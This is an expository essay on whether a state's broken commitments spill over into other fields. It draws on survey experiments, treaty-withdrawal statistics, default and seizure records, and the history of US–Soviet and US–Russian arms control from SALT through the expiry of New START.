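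In both countries, conduct on a distant subject affected support for a trade deal, though less than conduct on trade itself. The American results partly match Downs and Jones's ranking of subjects, since military promises mattered more than environmental ones. But broken human rights promises did about as much damage as military ones, which their ranking does not predict.

Human rights may stand out because the experiment measured which deal people preferred, not which partner they expected to comply. Someone might reject a deal with a government that abuses human rights or has broken military promises, as a punishment or out of disgust, while still expecting it to lower its tariffs as agreed. Schweinberger asked about trustworthiness in the first experiment, and estimated that it accounted for about 60% of the effect of a partner's trade record among Americans and about 40% among the Chinese.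 These figures are uncertain because participants rated the partner's trustworthiness after giving their view of the deal, and may have been justifying that view. No such estimate exists for military promises.

People also judge a leader's resolve by her actions on distant subjects. In *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, participants learned what a leader had done at home and abroad and predicted whether she would stand firm in a future international crisis. Violently suppressing protests affected their predictions as much as fighting in an earlier crisis did. Even bargaining hard over health care reform had some effect. Domestic choices mattered more when they attracted more attention and when their costs resembled those of a crisis. Observers therefore seem able to consider how similar the costs are, as Downs and Jones's theory requires, at least when judging resolve.

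### When a country leaves a treaty

A government's conduct may also change how its own citizens feel about other agreements. The political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate studied this in the United States and Argentina, and described their results in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). They looked at withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The treaty allows members to withdraw, so leaving it is not a breach and is only loosely comparable to an unlawful attack.

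In early January 2025, Americans read expert predictions that the United States would probably leave the Paris Agreement, would probably stay, or might do either. Republicans who read that it would probably leave became less supportive of international law in general. The researchers questioned some participants again after Trump announced the withdrawal on January 20. Republicans' support for the Paris Agreement had fallen by 9.3 points, but their support for international law had not fallen any further.

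Argentines who read that their own country might leave a climate treaty also became less supportive of international law and of other agreements. The drop was probably concentrated in human rights and security institutions, with little effect on economic or other environmental ones. If attitudes spread mainly between similar subjects, support for other environmental institutions should have fallen most, since they are the most similar to a climate treaty. Arias and Bassan-Nygate see a withdrawal mainly as a cue to the leader's supporters. If they are right, people may be learning which institutions their side opposes rather than how reliable treaties are.

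Other Argentines read that the United States had left. Their support for the Paris Agreement, international law and other institutions did not change meaningfully. The reported results do not cover whether they trusted American promises less, which could happen even if they valued international law as highly as before.

### From survey answers to government decisions

All these experiments sampled the general public, but ministers and diplomats decide whether to sign a treaty. Cebul and colleagues reviewed evidence that such elites tend to be more patient than ordinary citizens and better at anticipating an opponent's actions. They found similar results among the participants who most resembled policymakers, and argued that officials would respond in the same direction, though not necessarily to the same degree. That argument is reasonable for assurances in a crisis, but less certain for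 the spread of distrust between subjects, where expertise could matter a great deal. A fisheries negotiator may have twenty years of catch reports from the attacker and not need to infer anything from a bombing. Survey participants know only what the scenario tells them, so they may rely on the breach more than an expert would. Morse and Pratt did find similar reactions among officials and the public, but only to questions about punishment.

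The stories also make a breach unusually prominent. Participants read a few paragraphs and answered within minutes, whereas real governments hear about an attack alongside years of other news. *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* used real countries partly to address this, so participants could draw on what they already thought of South Korea, but it acknowledged that in practice other information can obscure a single violation. The experiments could also understate the effect of a real bombing, because none used an event of that scale and a bombing would attract far more attention than a monitor's report about prisoners.

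Finally, survey participants can report distrust without bearing its consequences. A participant who rates China's promises half a point lower does not have to pay for extra inspections, give up a market or explain a failed negotiation to voters. Takei's participants reported less faith in a government's commitments but were not clearly less willing to work with it. A real government has stronger reasons than they did to keep cooperating when an agreement is valuable.

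## What treaty and financial records show about spillover

A government that declines to ratify a treaty gives up whatever the treaty offered, while a survey participant gives up nothing by rejecting a hypothetical one. The United Nations keeps a public register of treaties and the states that join or leave them. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses this register to test whether governments avoid new agreements with a state that has left an old one. Leaving a treaty is usually lawful, but it ends a commitment that others relied on, and it happens often enough for statistical study.

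### How governments treat a state that leaves a treaty

Schmidt studied unilateral exits, in which one state leaves a treaty with three or more parties while the others remain bound by it. Three theories predict different reactions. If governments learn from an exit that a state's commitments are unreliable, all of them should become less willing to make agreements with it, because exits are public. If an exit is only a symptom of an earlier change, such as a new government with different aims, cooperation should start falling before the exit. Schmidt's own theory is that leaving damages a state's relations with the treaty's other members, who lose the benefits of its cooperation and have to defend the treaty in public. If so, only those members should cooperate less with it.

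The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties and 74,255 ratifications from 1945 through 2010. States withdrew 1,430 times, but many withdrawals were coordinated, as when members replaced an old agreement with a new one. Schmidt classified 572 as unilateral and focused on the 222 that were the first from their treaty, because one exit often prompts others and governments might have adjusted to the later ones in advance.

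Schmidt measured a government's cooperation with a departing state by counting the treaties the government ratified each year that the departing state had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's score toward the United States that year was four. Because the departing state already belonged to every treaty counted, a lower score reflects other governments' decisions. Departing states joined fewer treaties themselves after an exit, but they did not avoid their former partners more than they avoided other states.

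The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change among members with the change among non-members. Schmidt illustrates it with an imaginary treaty that has two remaining members and four non-members. Before the exit, each remaining member joined the departing state in an average of 1.5 other treaties. Afterwards the average was 0.5, a fall of 1. The average for non-members fell from 1 to 0.5. This fall of 0.5 represents the general trend, so the estimated effect of the exit is the remaining 0.5 of the members' decline.

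This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Schmidt therefore matched each member with up to five non-members that had been similar over the previous four years on measures including power, democracy, trade with the departing state and the number of treaties shared with it. The matched groups had followed similar trends before the exit.

In the seven years starting with the exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state, relative to non-members. Schmidt's summary of the article for the *American Journal of Political Science* rounds this to 7–8%. The effect was 5.3% one year after the exit and reached 9.8% after four years. The average treaty has about 25 members, which together would normally ratify agreements with the departing state about 368 times in seven years. After an exit they do so about 339 times, a drop of little more than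 one ratification per member on average.

Non-members' ratifications did not change significantly. Schmidt repeated the analysis with false exit dates, set one to five years before the real ones, and found no consistent sign that members had begun to pull back before the actual exit.

### Damaged relations or a damaged reputation

Non-members could learn of these exits as easily as members could, but on average they did not become more cautious. They should have if leaving a treaty showed that a state was generally unreliable. Schmidt considered whether non-members had failed to notice the exits. In that case, the gap between members and non-members should have been widest for small, obscure treaties, but it was wider for treaties with at least 20 members. The effect was also stronger when a major power left or when the treaty was the charter of an international organization.

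France's departure in 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces shows how the damage can happen. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials to avoid reprisals, however tempting. When Charles de Gaulle said that American troops must leave France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk nevertheless asked whether that included those buried in its military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials then tried to punish France by seeking tougher terms in negotiations over French troops in Germany. NATO members also ratified fewer agreements with France, relative to other states, until about the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970.

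Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Schmidt takes this as a sign that outsiders did not doubt French promises, but the Soviet Union had much to gain from a split in NATO and would have welcomed a treaty even if it doubted that France would keep it. The officials' anger is better evidence, because it shows that members had a motive to pull back regardless of what they expected France to do next.

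Across all the exits, the effect was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leader within six years. Members seem to blame the country for an exit, not just its leader. The French case was unusual because many officials blamed de Gaulle personally and expected to wait until he left office.

The results are strong evidence against a single reputation that falls with every partner whenever a state gives up a commitment. They are weaker evidence against a reputation that differs by partner, which Downs and Jones also thought possible. Members may conclude that the departing state places little value on its agreements with them, while non-members have no reason to think the same about their own agreements. The members' ratifications would fall whether they doubted the state's reliability or were angry.

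Treaty exits are also a poor test of how governments react to a broken promise, because the timing violated the treaty's own exit rules in only two of the 222 cases. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China gave no notice instead of six months when it left the International Rice Commission. The other states used a right to leave that their partners had granted them. Many also gave ample warning, which limits the damage to reputation in Guzman's model. For example, Australia's prime minister regretted the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but noted that Donald Trump had long promised it.

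*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, found that the states most prone to leave are often those most invested in global cooperation, such as Canada and Sweden. This holds even after allowing for the number of treaties they join. A government that took every exit as a sign of bad faith would distrust some of the most willing partners available. Non-members' calm after a lawful exit therefore doesn't show that they would remain calm after an unlawful attack.

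*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 and argues that leaving hurts a state's reputation as a reliable partner and can lower its credibility with other countries and with markets. Schmidt's data on governments support a narrower claim. If investors do react, damaged diplomatic relations are probably not the reason, since investors were never members of the organization and the state broke no promise to them.

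Treating all outsiders alike may also be a mistake. Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) and *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012) by Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues examined how reputation affects a state's chances of finding allies. Crescenzi and colleagues argued that a government judges a possible ally by how it has treated comparable states, especially those with foreign policies like the government's own. A small state might therefore learn a great deal from how a great power treated another small state in a similar position, and an average over all non-members could hide its reaction. Because both studies cover only alliances, they bear on whether distrust spreads from one partner to another, but not on whether it spreads to other subjects such as fishing.

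### Which exits affect other subjects

Schmidt expected reactions to depend on how directly an exit hurts the remaining members. A state that leaves a trade or arms agreement can gain at the expense of partners that have already cut their tariffs or limited their weapons. Leaving an environmental agreement spreads the harm thinly over many countries and years, and leaving a human rights treaty mostly affects the state's own population.

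Schmidt therefore divided the exits into two groups, 129 from economic or security treaties and 112 from environmental or human rights treaties. Some treaties belong to both groups. Exits in each group reduced later ratifications of treaties in the same group. Exits from economic and security treaties also clearly reduced ratifications of environmental and human rights treaties. The effect in the other direction was weaker, and in one test, members appeared to have begun pulling back before the exit, so the exit may not have caused all of that effect.

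As far as Schmidt knew, this was the first statistical evidence that ending a commitment in one field reduces cooperation in others. The pattern matches the special weight Downs and Jones gave to trade and security, but Schmidt argues that exits in these fields hurt partners more and so give them more reason to retaliate.

Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, a label that here also covers subjects such as narcotics and policing. That is too few to conclude much about security treaties on their own. At least 120 of the 129 exits in the first group were therefore from economic treaties with no security label, so the finding for economic and security treaties together is almost entirely about economic ones.

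Another weakness is that some treaties belong to both groups. If a state leaves a treaty on trade and pollution, and its partners then avoid another pollution treaty, the analysis could count this as an economic exit reducing environmental cooperation, even though both treaties cover pollution. When Schmidt removed these overlapping treaties, 77 economic and security exits and 60 environmental and human rights exits remained. Effects across the two groups became smaller, but economic and security exits still reduced cooperation on the environment and human rights.

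The grouping also makes it hard to apply the results to the opening case. Schmidt counted treaties that the UN labels "fishing and fisheries" as economic, and grouped economic treaties with security treaties. If a state left an arms treaty and its partners then refused to join it in a fishing treaty, the analysis would record an effect within one group. Readers therefore can't tell from either set of results whether distrust spreads from arms treaties to fishing treaties.

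Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, found that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members adopted more reforms to it, apparently to keep it working. But reforms became less frequent in similar treaties with comparable memberships, and this decline more than offset the increase. The departing state may still belong to those other treaties, so bad relations can obstruct decisions that need its agreement. This supports the idea that the harm from an exit spreads beyond one treaty. It doesn't show how far the harm spreads between subjects, because the comparison was with similar treaties, and it is even harder to tell from a stalled reform than from a missing ratification which government was unwilling and why.

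### From a lawful exit to an unlawful attack

Schmidt suspected that the estimates understate the harm from broken commitments. States rarely report their own violations, so the register mostly leaves out states that stop complying without formally withdrawing. It also includes exits from treaties that nobody cared about. If members react measurably to a lawful departure from an average treaty, they might react more strongly to a serious breach. An armed attack also attracts enormous attention and harms some states directly, and Schmidt found that both increase the effect.

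That reasoning is persuasive for the target and its friends, whose relations with the attacker are sure to suffer, but its implications for third states are much less clear. The important distinction in Schmidt's theory is between states that shared the broken commitment and those that did not. Nearly every state is a party to the UN Charter, so on a literal reading all of them should pull back after an unlawful attack. But if direct involvement in the quarrel is what counts, a distant third state is more like a non-member and should carry on as before. The theory doesn't settle which reading is right, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about the dozen countries in the opening case.

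Researchers also cannot repeat Schmidt's comparison for armed attacks, because almost every state has joined the Charter and there are almost no non-members to compare. They could instead compare the target's allies and neighbors with similar but more distant states. To test whether illegality matters, they would also have to compare attacks that most governments accepted as self-defense with attacks that most governments rejected.

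Even then, attackers might hide some of the damage by seeking out new commitments. The United States rejoined UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organization, in 2003 after almost two decades away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that it returned partly because of reforms at UNESCO and partly to win international support for the Iraq war. Anyone counting memberships would have recorded more American cooperation in the year of the invasion.

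Membership records show some direct consequences of force on unrelated subjects. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the UN World Tourism Organization and the Council of the Baltic Sea States suspended it. Tourism has little to do with the ban on force, so the tourism suspension is clear evidence of spillover in cooperation, but it is poor evidence of spillover in trust. Other members had little to fear from Russian cheating on tourism, and by the test Downs and Jones proposed, the suspension looks like punishment.

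### Defaults and seizures of foreign property

Financial records offer another way to look for spillover, because governments promise foreign investors both to repay loans and not to take over foreign-owned mines, factories and oil fields. In *Sovereign Theft*, Tomz and Wright (2008) asked whether governments that break one of these promises also break the other.

They distinguished "narrow" penalties from "broad" ones. If penalties are narrow, a government that stops paying its debts loses only the goodwill of lenders, and one that seizes property loses only the goodwill of direct investors. If penalties are broad, either act damages relations with all investors, because they retaliate together or conclude that the government cannot be trusted with anything.

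Suppose, in arbitrary units, that keeping both promises is worth 12 to a government, and that it could gain 4 by seizing a foreign mine. With narrow penalties, each promise is worth 6 on its own. The government would lose 6 by seizing the mine, whether or not it had already defaulted, so it leaves the mine alone. With broad penalties, keeping only one promise might be worth just 2, the same proportion that Tomz and Wright used in their simulation. Before a default, seizing the mine would reduce the value of the government's reputation from 12 to 2, a loss much larger than the gain of 4. After a default, it would lose only the remaining 2, so it seizes the mine as well.

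If the penalty for breaking one promise extends to others, defaults and seizures should happen together, because a government that has already ruined its reputation has little reason to keep its other promises. By the same logic, if a state has a single reputation across all its agreements, it would have little reason to keep its trade agreements after attacking another state in breach of the UN Charter.

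Tomz and Wright compiled defaults and seizures from 1929 to 2004 and found that defaults were most common in the 1930s and 1980s, and seizures in the 1970s. This suggests that penalties are narrow and that governments can cheat one kind of investor while keeping the confidence of another. Tomz and Wright acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that governments may simply have taken whichever kind of investment was more plentiful. Foreigners held relatively more direct investments in developing countries in the 1970s and relatively more loans in the 1980s.

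The records look different when sorted by country. The table counts the countries that Tomz and Wright listed, including some that no longer exist.

| | Never seized foreign property | Seized foreign property at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 | 14 |
| Defaulted at least once | 35 | 60 |

Nearly 70% of the countries either defaulted and seized property or did neither, a pattern that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Of the 95 that defaulted at some point, 63% also seized property, compared with 21% of the 67 that never defaulted. An investor who knew only that a country had once defaulted would have been right to think it about three times as likely to seize property as one that had never defaulted.

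This is some of the best evidence that a broken promise on one subject can be informative about another. It supports using a government's record on one subject to judge its promises on others, but not the idea that governments suffer everywhere for breaking a promise. Poverty and unstable government may make countries more likely to break both kinds of promise, so the link need not come from a general disregard for promises. Some of the countries that broke neither, such as Armenia and Slovakia, became independent only in the early 1990s and had much less time to break either. Both promises were also made to foreign investors, so they are much more alike than a promise not to attack and a promise about cod fishing.

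Default may also affect trade. Tomz and Wright cite work by the economist Andrew Rose, who found that countries traded less after defaulting, perhaps because creditors' governments imposed sanctions. Other economists then found that the declines were unrelated to which countries held the debt, which is hard to explain if creditors were punishing defaulters. In a separate study of three centuries of government borrowing, Tomz found no evidence that governments explicitly used trade sanctions to punish default. Lost trust might instead explain the declines, but so might the economic crisis that led to the default, since a country short of money buys less from everyone.

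### Seizures and credit ratings

Credit ratings come closer to measuring belief in a government's promises. Agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade governments on how likely they are to repay their bonds. The agencies sell these predictions and have not lost a mine or factory themselves, so a lower grade is less likely than a trade ban to be a punishment.

In a sample of up to 59 developing countries between 1996 and 2016, seizing foreign property lowered a country's credit ratings the following year. On a scale from 0 to 16, its S&P rating fell by an average of 0.48 points, or about 11%, and its Moody's rating by 0.39 points, or about 9%. These estimates control for economic growth, inflation, trade, past defaults and other influences on ratings. For example, when Argentina took over the oil company YPF from its Spanish majority owner in 2012, both agencies gave the country a negative outlook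 and downgraded it shortly afterwards.

Investors' formal claims over outright seizures were associated with significantly lower ratings, but claims over indirect seizures, in which a government reduces an investment's value through taxes or regulation, were not. This fits Guzman's view that clear violations damage a state's reputation more than ambiguous ones do.

Seizures discourage new foreign investment, which leaves a government with less revenue to repay its debts. This accounted for roughly a tenth of the fall in ratings and had nothing to do with honesty. A further 29% to 32% came through lower scores on an index of the rule of law, which fits the idea that the agencies saw a seizure as a sign of how the government treats its legal obligations. Poor ratings, which make borrowing harder, also made governments more likely to seize property. Ratings still fell after a statistical correction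 for this, which used seizures by other countries in the region to isolate the effect of a country's own.

Bond investors have not always agreed with the agencies. The political scientist Rachel Wellhausen found in 2015 that the interest rates on a government's bonds tended to fall in the months after it mistreated foreign investors, apparently because the money it gained made repayment easier. She used a broad definition of mistreatment that included tax and regulatory changes. She also looked only one to six months ahead, whereas the agencies try to look three to five years ahead. Lenders may think less of a government's principles but still consider its bonds safer in the short term.

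Moody's says in its published method that property seizures may make default more likely, and S&P's method treats them as a sign of weak respect for property rights. Rating agencies have no comparable reason to expect a default after a bombing raid, unless they think the war will drain the treasury or bring on sanctions.

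## Nuclear arms control between great powers after invasions and bombings

The records of treaty exits and seized property include few armed attacks. The history of nuclear arms talks includes more, because the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, were often negotiating over missiles when one of them invaded or bombed another country. Official documents and statements from the time give some of the reasons for the delays that followed.

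A government may put off an agreement because it distrusts the attacker or wants to punish it, but also because it lacks the votes at home or no longer wants the agreement now that its military needs have changed. If distrust is the cause, the documents should show officials predicting that the attacker will cheat.

### Czechoslovakia and the start of SALT

In the last two years of his presidency, Lyndon Johnson pressed Moscow for talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders put him off by tying the talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. They had frozen much of the relationship in 1965, after American planes bombed North Vietnam while Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, was visiting Hanoi. American diplomats called this a "controlled" freeze because Moscow made exceptions for agreements it badly wanted. One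 exception was the Outer Space Treaty, which it signed in January 1967. The US ambassador, Foy Kohler, thought the Soviets had pursued that treaty because they could not afford an arms race in space.

Kosygin finally agreed to missile talks in June 1968. On August 19, Soviet leaders invited Johnson to a summit in Leningrad, and the next day Kosygin proposed that delegations start work in Geneva on September 30. In a letter, Kosygin (1968) included a draft announcement and suggested publishing it on August 22. But on the night of August 20, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its communist government's reforms, and the White House postponed its own announcement.

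Johnson had not realized how serious the situation in Czechoslovakia was, and news of the invasion shocked him. According to his memoir, quoted by the media company CAFE, he knew that drastic action there would derail the talks "at least for a time". Yet by September he was asking the Soviet ambassador about a summit again. Charles Bohlen, a senior State Department expert on the Soviet Union, objected that a summit would look to other countries like condoning the invasion and would undercut efforts to strengthen NATO. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, wanted the Kremlin to set a date for withdrawing its troops. The Office of the Historian's summary mentions no official who argued that Moscow would cheat on missile limits because it had invaded an ally.

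In late November, the secretaries of state and defense advised Johnson to go ahead, and his staff planned a summit in Geneva for mid-December. By then Richard Nixon had won the presidential election and told Moscow that he "seriously objected". The Kremlin gave no firm answer, and the White House dropped the idea.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, according to the Pakistani weekly The Friday Times. That was more than 13 months after the date Kosygin had proposed. American officials held off for the first few months because they did not want to seem to reward the invasion. Most of the remaining delay came from the change of president. Clark Clifford, the defense secretary, had predicted that a Nixon team might need a year to get ready.

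### The mining of Haiphong and SALT I

The United States used force in 1972, after North Vietnam launched a major offensive against the South on March 30. Nixon bombed the North and, in May, mined the harbor of Haiphong, a central source of supplies for the communist forces. American bombers also accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships (Nixon Foundation, 2018). Nixon was due in Moscow on May 22 to sign the first SALT agreements.

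Nixon knew that the Soviet government might cancel the summit. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that the summit could not be the "primary consideration" and that he would cancel it himself unless the situation improved. But the summit opened on time, and the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defenses (the ABM Treaty), a first agreement on offensive missiles, and an accord to prevent incidents at sea.

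In *Mr Nixon's Mission to Moscow*, a newspaper column from the time, the Indian journalist Girilal Jain called it remarkable that Nixon's visit was taking place at all. He noted that Nikita Khrushchev had broken up a 1960 summit in Paris over an American spy plane, and that Johnson had dropped his own trip after the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

The United States said it was helping South Vietnam defend itself, so the legality of the mining was contested. But Soviet leaders had been calling the Americans aggressors in Vietnam since 1965. If they believed what they said, they signed with a government they thought was breaking the UN Charter at that moment and harming their ally and their own ships. They may already have thought so badly of American promises that the mining changed little. They also had much to gain, including a limit on American missile defenses. Nixon had visited Beijing in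 February, so canceling might have pushed the United States closer to their Chinese rivals.

### Afghanistan and SALT II

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited both sides' missiles and bombers. The US Senate had not yet voted on it when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. On January 3, 1980, the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked the Senate to delay its debate because the invasion, "in defiance of the United Nations Charter", made it inappropriate to consider the treaty then. It also said that ratification was still in the national security interest of the United States.

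The president would have had trouble saying that if he had expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had set out the approach in a memo the day before. The administration would leave the treaty on the Senate's calendar without seeking a vote and say publicly that SALT was important "irrespective of the tone of our relationship with the Soviet Union".

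The other measures look like punishment. In his televised *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, Carter stopped sales of advanced technology, canceled deliveries of 17 million tons of grain, and severely curtailed Soviet fishing in American waters. The fishing restrictions are a real example of an invasion affecting fishing rights. They suggest punishment by the test that Downs and Jones proposed, because the United States had little to fear from Soviet cheating on fish, while Soviet fleets lost valuable access. The ban on technology sales is less clearly punishment, because it also kept useful equipment from a dangerous rival.

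Carter was careful to keep his own country's promises. The 17 million tons were sales beyond what the United States had committed to supply. The United States kept licensing the 8 million tons a year that a 1975 agreement guaranteed, even while Carter accused the Soviet Union of a "callous violation of international law".

The invasion did change American opinions of the Soviet government. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the US military in the SALT negotiations, recalled in an oral history that Carter said he had learned more about the Soviets in two weeks than in all the time before. Carter wanted time to "assess Soviet actions and intentions". But he was judging the Soviet government's aims in the world, and he did not use that judgment to predict missile counts.

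SALT II was already in trouble before the invasion. Rowny thought it had about 55 votes in the Senate, short of the two-thirds it needed, and had been "dead in the water for several months". He had reason to say so because he opposed the treaty, but others had doubts too. A January 1980 press report in the CIA Reading Room describes senators and officials disagreeing about whether the treaty had been moribund before the invasion. In his December *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter (1979) had answered senators worried about the military balance. The invasion may have given him a dignified way to avoid a defeat in the Senate.

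The Senate never voted on the treaty, yet both countries largely kept to its limits for years. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. His administration accused Moscow of several violations and exceeded the limits in late 1986. The two governments had opened new talks on nuclear missiles in 1981. In December 1987, they signed a treaty eliminating their land-based medium-range missiles, while Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan.

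### Iraq, Yugoslavia and START II

START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, would have limited each side to 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one warhead. The US Senate approved it in 1996. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had sent it to the Duma, the lower house of parliament, in June 1995, but the Duma took almost five years to approve it.

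In December 1998 the Duma finally seemed close to voting on START II ratification. On December 16 the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on Iraq, and the Duma postponed the vote. Russia recalled its ambassador from Washington and condemned the strikes as a flagrant violation of international law. An aide to Yeltsin said, "You can forget about START II ratification," according to Cerniello's *Duma Drafts Resolution Then Postpones Vote on START II*.

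After a three-month pause, the Duma returned to the treaty in March 1999 and scheduled a debate for April 2. On March 23, Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov was flying to Washington when he learned that NATO was about to bomb Yugoslavia, and he had his plane turn back over the Atlantic. The bombing began the next day without the Security Council's authorization. On March 26, Primakov asked the Duma to postpone the debate.

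Russian officials spoke of anger and a poisoned political climate, but the ministers responsible for security did not argue that the United States would break START II. According to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Strikes Against Yugoslavia Cloud U.S.-Russian Arms Control*, the foreign and defense ministers defended the treaty in the same session at which the Duma condemned NATO. They did so because Russia could not afford to keep its existing forces, and officials argued that only the treaty would reduce American forces too.

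Domestic politics accounts for much of the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) lists many obstacles that came before the bombings. The Duma had refused to take up Yeltsin's priorities after he forced it to accept his choice of prime minister in April 1998. The Communists, who led the opposition to the treaty, had held up the debate earlier in December 1998 because no law funded Russia's nuclear forces. Others objected to NATO's expansion and American missile defense plans. Kudrik (1998), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported that when the strikes on Iraq began, the deputy Alexander Shokhin predicted that the left would use them to delay the decision further.

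Some critics in the Duma worried that the United States might later leave START II and put stored warheads back on its missiles, about 2,000 by their calculation. That fear came from the treaty's terms and was older than the air strikes, though the strikes may have made it more persuasive.

Russia kept cooperating where it earned money from doing so. On the day NATO began bombing, the Russian atomic energy minister and the US energy secretary signed an agreement that rescued a $12 billion deal, under which the United States was buying reactor fuel made from the uranium in dismantled Russian warheads. Two days later, a Russian defense official said the ministry would stop working with the Pentagon on the "Y2K" computer problem, which threatened to disrupt missile warning systems at the turn of the millennium. Stopping this work looks like a protest, because a false alarm would have endangered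 both countries, and a government that had come to fear the United States should have wanted the cooperation more than before.

By June 1999, the month the bombing ended, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton had agreed to further talks on missile cuts and defenses. The Duma postponed START II again in December. Elections that month weakened the Communists, Yeltsin resigned, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, won the Duma's approval of the treaty on April 14, 2000. The Los Angeles Times (2000) attributed the delay to both domestic politics and American military action. START II never took effect because Russia had made it conditional on missile defense agreements that the US Senate did not approve. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

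### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during the same air campaign, American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and wounding more than 20 other people. The United States apologized and said the bombing was a mistake. China's government called the explanation unconvincing and the bombing a flagrant violation of the rules protecting diplomats. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, Beijing demanded a public apology, a full investigation and severe punishment for those responsible. It also suspended several kinds of talks, some of which resumed much sooner than others.

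| Talks with the United States | China stopped them | They resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the World Trade Organization | May 1999 | September 1999, with a deal on November 15 |
| Military relations | May 1999 | Agreed in January 2000 |
| Arms control and nonproliferation | May 1999 | July 2000 |
| Human rights | May 1999 | No date set by late 2000 |

The trade deal was very valuable to China. An American trade negotiator told *Time* that it was "95% together" in April, and that everything then stopped until the two presidents met in Auckland in September. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Bilateral Agreement on China's Entry into the WTO* attributes the pause to the damaged "atmosphere" and calls the result "win-win".

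Domestic politics lengthened the pause. Fewsmith (1999) argues in *China and the WTO* that the bombing put Chinese leaders who favored the deal on the defensive, soon after Washington had rejected a generous Chinese offer in April. Nationalist opponents accused President Jiang Zemin of "selling out the country".

Distrust does not explain the order in the table well. If China had feared American cheating, it should have been most careful about the trade deal, which required it to open its markets in exchange for American commitments. Talks about arms control or human rights committed China to nothing, so stopping them gave it no protection. Washington wanted something from Beijing on both subjects, and withholding the talks let China show anger while giving up little. China signed the trade deal a month before the two governments settled compensation for the embassy building. The gap in arms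 control talks was also longer than the bombing can explain. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-China Arms Talks Resume*, the July 2000 round was the first formal one since November 1998.

China has since suspended such talks when nobody had used force. In 2024 it halted arms control consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which its spokesman said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to China Daily. This suggests that Beijing suspends these talks over many kinds of grievance, so the 1999 suspension is weak evidence that an unlawful attack changed how China viewed American promises.

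### Crimea, Ukraine and the end of New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Three years later, Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. This violated both the UN Charter and Russia's 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia had made that promise alongside the United States and Britain when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. If distrust spreads most between similar agreements, breaking a promise from a nuclear disarmament deal should have badly damaged the next nuclear deal.

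New START carried on almost undisturbed. The United States and Russia both met its limits by the February 2018 deadline, and they kept inspecting each other's bases until the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, which its terms allowed them to do once. The extension didn't need a vote in the US Senate, where SALT II had stalled. Ukraine, as the victim, had much more reason to doubt Russian promises than the United States did.

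The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did more damage. The United States broke off a dialogue on nuclear stability after three meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). By that autumn, the Biden administration was trying to revive New START talks, according to the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2022) in *New New START or New Finish?*, who asked how anyone could conduct on-site inspections during a war.

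Russia, the attacker, then withheld its own cooperation by refusing to let inspections restart and suspending the treaty in February 2023, though it promised to keep to the limits. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) says one reason was that the two sides were carrying out parts of the treaty unsatisfactorily. Putin had been blunter when he announced the suspension, calling it absurd to admit American inspectors to bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. His argument combines an attempt to pressure Washington over Ukraine with a fear of what inspectors might pass on. That fear is a kind of distrust, but it is directed at the state arming the victim.

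In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. A White House spokeswoman said this sounded "pretty good". The United States gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on either side's deployed strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

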